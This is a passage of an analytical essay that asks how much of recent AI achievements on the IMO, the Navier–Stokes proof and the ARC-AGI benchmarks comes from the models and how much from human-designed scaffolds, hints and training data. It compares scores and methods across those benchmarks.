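Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its Celia system. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organizers graded the answers.

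That rule prevents people from giving hints halfway through, but a company can still put hints in the prompt beforehand, so results from outside the companies are useful. InternetUA also reported that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and that all four scored 42.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models on the problems in Cline, an agent normally used for writing software. Graders marked the proofs without knowing which model had written them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, scored 30 points for 12 cents, just above the gold threshold of 29. One run with a one-point margin doesn't show that it would reliably win gold. But two years earlier, it had taken a team of experts, two specialized systems and several days of computation to score 28 points.

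### Who chose the method for Navier–Stokes?

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants can learn most of the standard methods in advance. In research, choosing the method can be the hardest part, so a short hint may help far more than a hint like "use induction" does on an olympiad problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification.

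These figures show how much work the agents did, but not how much direction people gave them. A person could have decided to look for a blow-up with an outside force, suggested a strategy in the prompts or divided the problem among the agents. The computer check confirms that the proof is correct, but doesn't show who came up with the ideas.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on a related, unpublished approach. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that they developed some of it with OpenAI's Codex and say it may have influenced OpenAI's result without acknowledgement. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) described the allegation as profiting from leaked research details.

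OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, called the credit for the result murky. Voss also reported that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September criticizing AI labs for putting competitive speed ahead of verification and attribution.

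The dispute involves two ways the method could have reached the agents. The model might have learned the idea by training on the pair's work in Codex, and a search of the training data could help settle this. Or somebody at OpenAI who had heard that a particular approach was promising could have passed it on in a single sentence without seeing a draft. Dated copies of the instructions to the agents would be the best evidence about that. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer because Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors.

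Even if OpenAI got the method from Buckmaster and Alpöge, its agents would deserve credit for turning it into a complete proof, though much less for originality. If the agents found the method themselves, they did the part of the work that people did for BACON and, to a lesser extent, for AlphaGeometry.

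## Did AI solve the ARC puzzles, or did its designers' search and training methods?

Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence introduced a set of coloured-grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one in advance. Engineers instead prepared for the test as a whole, and the best scores rose from about 20% in 2020 to 98.5% in 2026. The first winning program relied almost entirely on its designer's knowledge of grids. Today's best models don't need a scaffold written for the puzzles, but their developers may have trained them on many similar ones.

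### What a puzzle looks like

Each puzzle shows typically three pairs of input and output grids, and at least one extra input grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to the extra grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours for each cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, works through a fairly easy ARC puzzle. The first input is a black grid containing a red square, four cells wide, with a yellow square two cells wide in its centre. The output grid is only four cells wide and is filled by a yellow square with a red square in its centre. The other examples use different colours, sizes and positions. The rule is to cut out the larger square and swap the two colours.

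People find these puzzles easy. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report that two people who tried the hidden test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, came out in 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals, but each was solved by at least two untrained testers.

### Whose knowledge did the 2020 winner use?

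The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. Its author had written 142 elementary grid operations by hand, and the program tried chains of them until one turned every example input into its matching output. If the operations included one for cutting out the largest object and another for swapping two colours, chaining those two would solve Ferré's puzzle.

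With 142 operations there are about 20,000 chains of two and 2.9 million chains of three, so the search is practical only if short chains can solve the puzzles. That requires someone to choose operations that suit them. The program found the combinations, but its author had already worked out what kinds of changes occur in ARC grids. Ferré quotes the author's own assessment: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

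The program solved puzzles its author had never seen, so it was not relying on stored answers. But the puzzles were less varied than Chollet had intended. When Chollet and colleagues later pooled all the 2020 entries, they found that the teams had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, though no single entry had solved more than about 20%. All of these teams had used some form of brute-force search, and Chollet and his colleagues concluded that much of the test was not a useful measure of progress towards general intelligence.

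### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replaced the library of operations with a language model. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes the pipeline, which took about six days to build.

1. The prompt showed the puzzle to GPT-4o as images and as text. The text could include a list of the cells in each connected patch of colour and a list of the cells that changed between input and output.
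2. The prompt also included examples of careful reasoning, which Greenblatt had written by hand. Puzzles in which the grid changes size got one set of examples, and the rest got another.
3. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle, each one an attempt at the rule.
4. The scaffold ran the programs on the example pairs and chose the 12 most promising failures. It showed GPT-4o what each one had got wrong, and GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 revised programs.
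5. The programs that got every example right voted on the answer, and the scaffold submitted the three most popular answers.

Greenblatt measured how the score on 100 public test puzzles changed as the pipeline grew.

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, simple text grids | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, more detailed text | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt, more detailed text | 2,048 | 34% |
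| All prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,000 | 50% |

Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt without revision would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%. On an unpublished set of puzzles, the pipeline scored 43%, while GPT-4o scored 5% when it had to give the answer directly.

Some of the help was specific to the test. GPT-4o was very bad at seeing grids and couldn't read the colours in an image of more than 12 by 12 cells. The lists of coloured patches made up for this, but they also picked out the objects for the model, much as Brooks's researchers did with the chair and the bananas. The scaffold also rejected any answer identical to the test input, because no ARC puzzle has such an answer. But the scaffold had no stock of grid operations to search through, so GPT-4o had to come up with each rule and write it in an ordinary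 programming language.

Chollet had said that language models don't really put together new programs for unfamiliar tasks. Greenblatt thought the result made this claim hard to defend. Reaching 50% seems to require at least a little learning from each puzzle's examples. Choosing among a few thousand programs can't explain the score without that learning, because a few thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one. GPT-4o must therefore have learned something from the examples in its prompt, though Greenblatt agreed that it learned much less than a person would.

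Chollet, quoted by a commenter on the post, responded that Greenblatt had built a program search in which the language model supplied intuition about where to look and conventional software checked the candidates. Chollet had recommended this combination for years, so he saw the result as support for hybrid systems, not for language models alone. Greenblatt replied that human programmers are also much worse without a Python interpreter, and that if using one is enough to make a system a hybrid, the claim that hybrids are necessary isn't very interesting.

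Greenblatt was right that the rules came from the model. But GPT-4o was usually wrong, and it didn't have to recognize its correct answers because the scaffold tested its answers against the examples. The method also did badly on harder puzzles. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes about three months of work on a similar approach to ARC-AGI-2, which ended with a score of 1.67%.

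### How test-time training works

Teams in the main 2024 contest couldn't use GPT-4o. They had one modest GPU, no internet access and 12 hours for 100 puzzles. The leading teams relied on test-time training, which AlphaProof also used at the mathematical olympiad.

1. Before the contest, the team trains a small language model on ARC-style puzzles, including large numbers of artificial ones.
2. When a hidden puzzle arrives, software makes many altered copies of its example pairs by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them. The rule in Ferré's puzzle stays the same if every grid is upside down or if blue replaces red throughout. With eight orientations and 3.6 million ways to rearrange ten colours, three examples can become as many as the team has time for.
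3. The model trains briefly on these copies, which adjusts its weights to suit this one puzzle.
4. The adjusted model writes the answer grid directly, without a program.
5. A selection rule picks the answers to submit. The ARChitects, who won the contest, favoured answers that stayed the same when they altered the puzzle.
6. The next puzzle gets its own adjusted version of the original model.

The ARChitects scored 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win. No system that wrote its answers directly had scored above 11% without test-time training. These scores may be slightly inflated, because contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles since 2020, and each score could reveal a little about the puzzles.

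People contributed the practice puzzles and the insight that rotating or recolouring a puzzle preserves its rule. That insight is similar to the assumption about position in a convolutional network, because it applies to nearly every puzzle but doesn't solve any of them. The model still had to find each puzzle's rule from the examples.

Some very small networks can solve ARC puzzles with little or no training on other puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, which starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The 2020 winner solved about the same share of the hidden puzzles using 142 handmade operations.

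### NVARC's practice puzzles

In the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, an NVIDIA team called NVARC came first with 24.03%, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. NVARC used a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and each puzzle cost about 20 cents.

NVIDIA explained that the best reasoning methods were too slow for the contest, so the NVARC team decided to "move all complex reasoning offline into a synthetic data pipeline." Before the contest, the team built software in which larger open-weight models broke puzzles down into concepts and created new ones in stages. NVARC published 103,000 artificial puzzles and 3.2 million altered versions. After training on these puzzles, the small model mainly had to recognize familiar patterns and adapt them, using test-time training to fit each new puzzle.

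Most of this work isn't visible in the software that ran during the contest. Brooks made the same complaint about image recognition. The hidden puzzles were still new to NVARC, and its 24% score was well below what people can do, so the practice didn't cover everything. But a good part of the credit for the small model's score is due to the larger models and the people who directed them.

*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, which combines training on an expanded set of puzzles with test-time training and then generates about 180 candidate answers for each puzzle.

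### Loops that write, test and revise

Other developers put more powerful models in a loop. Jeremy Berman had followed Greenblatt's example in 2024, scoring 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with a pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote Python programs and improved the best ones. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes his switch to plain English for ARC-AGI-2, whose rules were often too complicated to write neatly in Python.

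In the new version, Grok-4 wrote 30 sets of instructions for solving the puzzle. Further calls to Grok-4 applied each set to the example inputs, and the scaffold scored each set by how many examples or cells it got right. If none was perfect, Grok-4 revised each of the best five. If that also failed, it combined the best five into five new sets. The pipeline scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best models alone scored 16% at the time.

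In late 2025 the company Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro. According to Chollet and colleagues, the loop raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because Google's own Deep Think mode scored 45% at $77 per puzzle, as TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5.

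These loops contain much less knowledge of grids than the 2020 program did. Proposing a rule, testing it and fixing the mistakes would work for any task that has examples to check against. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, still classed the loops it had seen as domain-specific and expected AI companies to build more general versions into their models.

Newer models soon outscored older models that used the loops. Imbue (2026), an AI company, used a loop to raise the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A few months later, the next model in the series, Kimi K3, scored 60.4% on ARC Prize's standard test without Imbue's loop. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap is large. As with o3 in programming contests, a better model raised the score more than the loop had.

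### Did the human contribution move into training?

By late 2026 the leading models had solved nearly all the puzzles in both sets. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize runs new models with the same open-source setup, so differences between developers' scaffolds can't explain the scores.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
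| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |

ARC Prize suspects that training now does some of what scaffolds used to do. Its standard prompt presents each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)." ARC's own displays use those colours for 3 and 6, so the model must have learned the colour code in training.

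*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing its later benchmark of interactive games, explains how a developer could go further. A model invents and solves new ARC-style puzzles, software checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the possibilities densely enough, every hidden puzzle will be close to one the model has practised, so the model will have little need to adapt to anything new. NVARC did something similar on a smaller scale, and NVIDIA has also published *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, a dataset of ARC puzzles for reinforcement learning.

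The colour code is weak evidence for this stronger claim. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with years of code and discussion that use the colour names, so a model could learn the code without special practice. Exposure also isn't enough for a high score. A commenter on Greenblatt's post said GPT-4o's training data had included the public puzzles, yet GPT-4o alone solved only 9% of the public test set. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the training was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

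There is good evidence that general reasoning mattered too. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, models that answered without first reasoning still did badly even on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models improved on these puzzles in the same period that they reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming, and practice on coloured grids can't explain their results in those subjects. But the reasoning itself may depend on practice. Berman thinks that models learn to reason separately about mathematics, code and other subjects, with only partial transfer between them. While working on ARC, he saw models reason for 20 minutes and then conclude that an obviously lopsided object was symmetrical.

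If skill at the grids came mostly from practice, it should weaken when the format changes. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. This fits the prediction, but the games also require exploration, and scores on them depend heavily on the choice of scaffold. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and use puzzles unlike any that developers could have copied, as *ARC-AGI-3* recommends for future hidden sets.

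Even then, the comparison with people would be uneven. The human testers had no training on ARC puzzles, whereas nobody outside the AI companies knows how many their models were trained on. CompressARC, which certainly had no prior training on them, scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. But it has only 76,000 parameters, so its score is weak evidence of how a large model would do if its developers had kept every ARC-style puzzle out of its training.

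## When does a scaffold count as general in the ARC-AGI-3 games?

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, and by November one had scored 100%. The scores depend unusually heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games in one scaffold and 99% in another. Some scaffolds only keep the model's recent reasoning available to it, which would help with almost any task. Others tell it how to investigate an unknown game, and it's less obvious whether they count as general.

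### Games without instructions

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called LS20, in which the player carries a symbol around a map and has to change its rotation and colour to match a target before running out of energy. The player can refuel at certain places, but only once at each. It has to discover all of this by trial and error.

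Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them had finished. Each game's first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score rewards players for using few actions. For each completed level it is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. If it takes 20, it gets 25%. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, and later levels count for more. A score of 100% is therefore much better than an average person's result. OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored 48%.

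Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for an hour, or write its own simulation of the game and try thousands of moves there, without lowering its score. A scaffold that helps a model plan ahead can therefore raise its score a lot.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and another 55 fully private games for its competition. These hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

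### What did ARC Prize rule out?

At launch, ARC Prize's official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Its policy, set out in *ARC-AGI-3*, was to discount task-specific and domain-specific preparation. A system is task-specific if its designers knew the games they tested it on. It is domain-specific if they built it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by writing strategies into the scaffold or by training the model on many imitation games. ARC Prize wanted the scores to reflect the models' general intelligence rather than the ingenuity people put into preparing for this one test.

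ARC Prize supported this policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build scaffolds with access to only three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, so the test format hadn't held it back. ARC Prize also concluded that success with an engineered scaffold doesn't carry over to unseen games. In its two examples, the Duke harness transferred very well to TR87, which the researchers hadn't seen, and not at all to another new game. This is a good reason to distrust a score from a few chosen games, but it doesn't show that every purpose-built scaffold fails on new ones.

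### Two settings that tripled a score

In July, OpenAI objected that the official setup understated its models' abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its researchers found when they examined the model's attempts.

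The setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame contains 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 frames. Rodionov (2026) notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that nine of the public levels have human baselines of at least 300 actions.

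OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history. *Compaction* summarizes a history that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

Neither setting contains any strategy for the games. The retained reasoning is the model's own, and a summary of earlier work is just as useful to an agent repairing a website. The settings do less well on the timing test, because OpenAI turned them on for the games after seeing a disappointing score. But it had built them for its products and didn't need to know anything about the games to use them.

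According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it gives every company's model the same setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. This is a reasonable way to compare companies, but a shared setup can still prevent every model from remembering its plans.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features from the model's developer to keep the model's private reasoning and compact long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

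| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's two features separately. But a model with its reasoning turned off should have little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from better handling of the history.

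Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning in the Standard harness. This may be because, when it couldn't reason privately, it did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

The memory features didn't solve the games by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. This comparison is a rough version of the replacement test, and it suggests that Astra contributed a great deal.

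ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under them. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter seems closer to the conditions for human testers, who could remember their plans between key presses. The Standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes, which is a useful skill but not the main one the games were meant to test.

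Comparing a score from one scaffold with a score from the other can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

The gap between the two scaffolds has persisted in newer models. The scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except Claude Fable 5.2's second score, which is the best in ARC Prize's list of results. The list doesn't name the scaffold, but the score is too high to have come from the Standard harness.

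| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead in the adapter.

Even when a scaffold is general, developers may have trained the model on similar games. Zeng and colleagues list when each model's training data ended. No listed model whose data ended before ARC-AGI-3 came out scored above 7.8% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose data ended later, scored 30.2% and 62.7% in the Standard harness. Training on similar games could explain this jump, but so could general progress. A late release alone doesn't ensure a high score, since Grok 4.7 came out in September and scored only 10%.

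### A GPU engineer plays video games

Most other scaffolds have scores only on the public set. ARC Prize requires entries on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* to be general-purpose, but developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize rarely checks.

NVIDIA built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. AVO has a memory that persists beyond the model's context window and a supervisor that suggests a different approach when the main agent gets stuck. In one project it worked for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced kernels up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. NVIDIA then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 100% on the public set and completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

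The agent does well on transfer and timing because NVIDIA developed it for a completely different job. The interface connecting it to the games is more specific, and NVIDIA based parts of it on VISTA, a scaffold other researchers built for interactive games. But the interface gives the model only the grid and the available actions, with no rules or goals.

It's much harder to tell how much AVO added. NVIDIA's headline compares AVO's 100% with the 30% that Claude Opus 5 scored alone, but the 30% comes from the harder semi-private games and a different reasoning effort. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as AVO's contribution. VISTA also completed all 183 levels with Claude Opus 5, in 7,542 actions. AVO's memory and supervisor, which were designed for week-long engineering projects, may have saved some actions, but the model could finish the games without them.

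### Schema and the method of a physicist

Zeng and colleagues designed Schema, the scaffold described in their paper, to make a model investigate a game much as a physicist might.

1. The agent writes a program that predicts the result of each action.
2. Schema replays all the recorded moves through this program and reports any wrong predictions, so that the agent can correct it.
3. The agent uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that reaches its goal. This takes no actions in the real game.
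4. Schema carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

In LS20, the program predicted that the carried symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. Schema dropped the rest of the plan, and the agent added a rule about the object that had changed the colour.

On the public set, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% in Schema, 58.7% in Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code, and about 20% in ARC Prize's basic setup. When the team first released Schema in July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reported 98.98%, but the team got that score by having Claude Opus 4.8 play first, having Fable 5 replay any game with a score below 80, and keeping the higher score. A player who faces an unknown game only once wouldn't have that second chance. The later paper reports each model separately.

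Schema's design contains no game rules, and it has worked outside ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules, released a month after Schema. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of its 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic scaffold. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic scaffold. In MazeBench, a large 3D world, Astra had collected 30 gems after 20,673 actions with Schema, compared with 23 in Codex. These are good transfer results, although each benchmark needed its own adapter and the team could have adjusted Schema between tests.

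Still, Schema is less general than a shell and a notes file. It relies on the agent being able to learn exact rules and check them by replaying the past. This works in ARC-AGI-3, where the same move in the same situation always has the same result, but it wouldn't be much use in a negotiation. The designers supplied a method for discovering rules, and the model had to discover the rules of each game. Schema is therefore a general tool for a certain kind of problem, but not a fully general-purpose scaffold.

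### Did the extra steps matter?

Rodionov had built a similar agent and wanted to know which parts were necessary. In June and July 2026 he compared four versions, all running in Codex with a shell and Python. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a working program that modelled the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth added ready-made templates and exact replay checks. Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two effort levels.

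| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program | Program with simplification | Simplification and replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

At high effort, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 24 points. Within each row, the best and worst versions differ by 5 to 14 points. Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four rows. The version with replay checks scored highest in every row, but it used about two to three times as many tokens, weighted by cost, as the version with the written description.

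In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed every public level, scored 96.0, and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It also finished BP35, which Opus 4.6 had failed to finish with or without the Duke harness. The version with replay checks scored 98.8.

Zeng and colleagues got a different result when they removed parts of Schema. On the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full scaffold and 58.8% when it had to describe the rules in prose rather than in a program. Removing the step-by-step check of each plan reduced the score more, to 52.4%. These results may be compatible with Rodionov's. Schema's planning tools need a program to search in, so removing the program also disables those tools. Rodionov's agents could still write temporary code when they weren't required to maintain a program.

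The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, has now played the public games in at least six scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Public-set score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official setup | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two memory settings | 38.3 |
| Codex, as tested by Zeng and colleagues | 62.3 |
| Rodionov's agent with a written description | 96.0 |
| Schema | 96.7 |
| Rodionov's agent with replay checks | 98.8 |

Different teams ran these tests, so small differences in score mean little. But the jump from 62.3 to 96.0 is large, and both agents ran in Codex, so the other prompts probably helped Rodionov's simplest version a lot. They told the agent to describe the game's rules and analyse each failed attempt. If it kept losing on the first level, a prompt suggested that it might have missed a simple visual cue. This advice doesn't give away any solutions, but it suits puzzle games much better than a task like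 preparing a tax return. Rodionov's experiment shows that a strong model didn't need the program or the replay checks, but it doesn't show that the model needed no guidance.

Each game was attempted only once, so luck can have a large effect on the scores. The version with replay checks scored 4.8 on one game with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, and 100 on the same game with the weaker GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents, but a model could still recognize a game from its appearance. He could not test the agents on the hidden sets because he had no access to them.

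### Purpose-built agents on hidden games

ARC Prize's 2026 competition provides some of the missing evidence. Entrants had to run their agents offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize scored the agents on unseen games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open-weight model in Codex, tested ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed and rejected rules in files. Frieder concluded that the score came from many design, inference and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

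These agents are domain-specific by ARC Prize's March definition, because their designers built them for this benchmark. But they played unfamiliar games well, so it's no longer plausible that engineered scaffolds help only with games their designers have studied. The scaffolds pass the transfer test within ARC-AGI-3, but a competition score can't show whether they would help outside it.

The competition also showed why the public games are a poor substitute for hidden ones. In ARC Prize's *ARC Prize 2026: ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, a report on the mid-year prizes, one winning entrant said that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score. The entrant had built a framework to generate several possible moves, compare them and play safe when the model was unsure, but the best run had all of these features turned off.

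### The tools that Astra wrote

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that saves a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. Astra could write and run its own programs, and it made a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, predict the effects of moves and search for a plan.

One game, TU93, resembles a maze with guards. Astra began with maze_solver.py, a program for finding routes. When it encountered combat, it wrote combat_solver.py, and it later added patrol_solver.py to predict the patrols' movements. It also wrote sync_state.py, which compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

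Schema's designers had built prediction checks and search tools into their scaffold, whereas Astra wrote its own. o3 had done something similar in programming contests when it began writing brute-force programs to test its answers. PRO-LONG's designers deserve credit for the searchable record, which would be useful in many long tasks, but the knowledge of mazes and guards in Astra's tools came from Astra.

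Astra also built models of the games without running code. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for its notes. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", records the order in which to move two coloured mechanisms. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this model-building as a genuine advance after years of arguing that AI needs explicit models of the world. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that, because its games have fixed rules and a clear way to win. A program that predicts a patrol perfectly in TU93 might be much less useful against a guard who sometimes changes direction at random.

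## How much help did language models get in playing Pokémon and Minecraft?

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a Pokémon game in which Claude was still stuck, but Gemini had a text map and specialized helpers that Claude lacked. Developers removed most of these aids over the next year, and by mid-2026 two models had finished a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, although the internet text used to train such models includes many Pokémon walkthroughs. In Minecraft, the best-known language-model agent played by calling functions that people had written for finding and mining blocks, and it received no images of the game.

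### What did Claude and Gemini see?

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores towns, forests and caves, catches creatures and fights battles with them, including eight against "gym leaders" who award badges. In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic set up a stream of Claude playing Red. That March, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started one of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Blue.

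Both scaffolds took a screenshot, read some data from the game's memory (RAM), sent both to the model and pressed the buttons it chose. Zhang's FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists Gemini's other aids. Details of Claude's aids come from *Research Notes*, an anonymous 2025 account of experiments with a basic version of Hershey's code, and from Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026).

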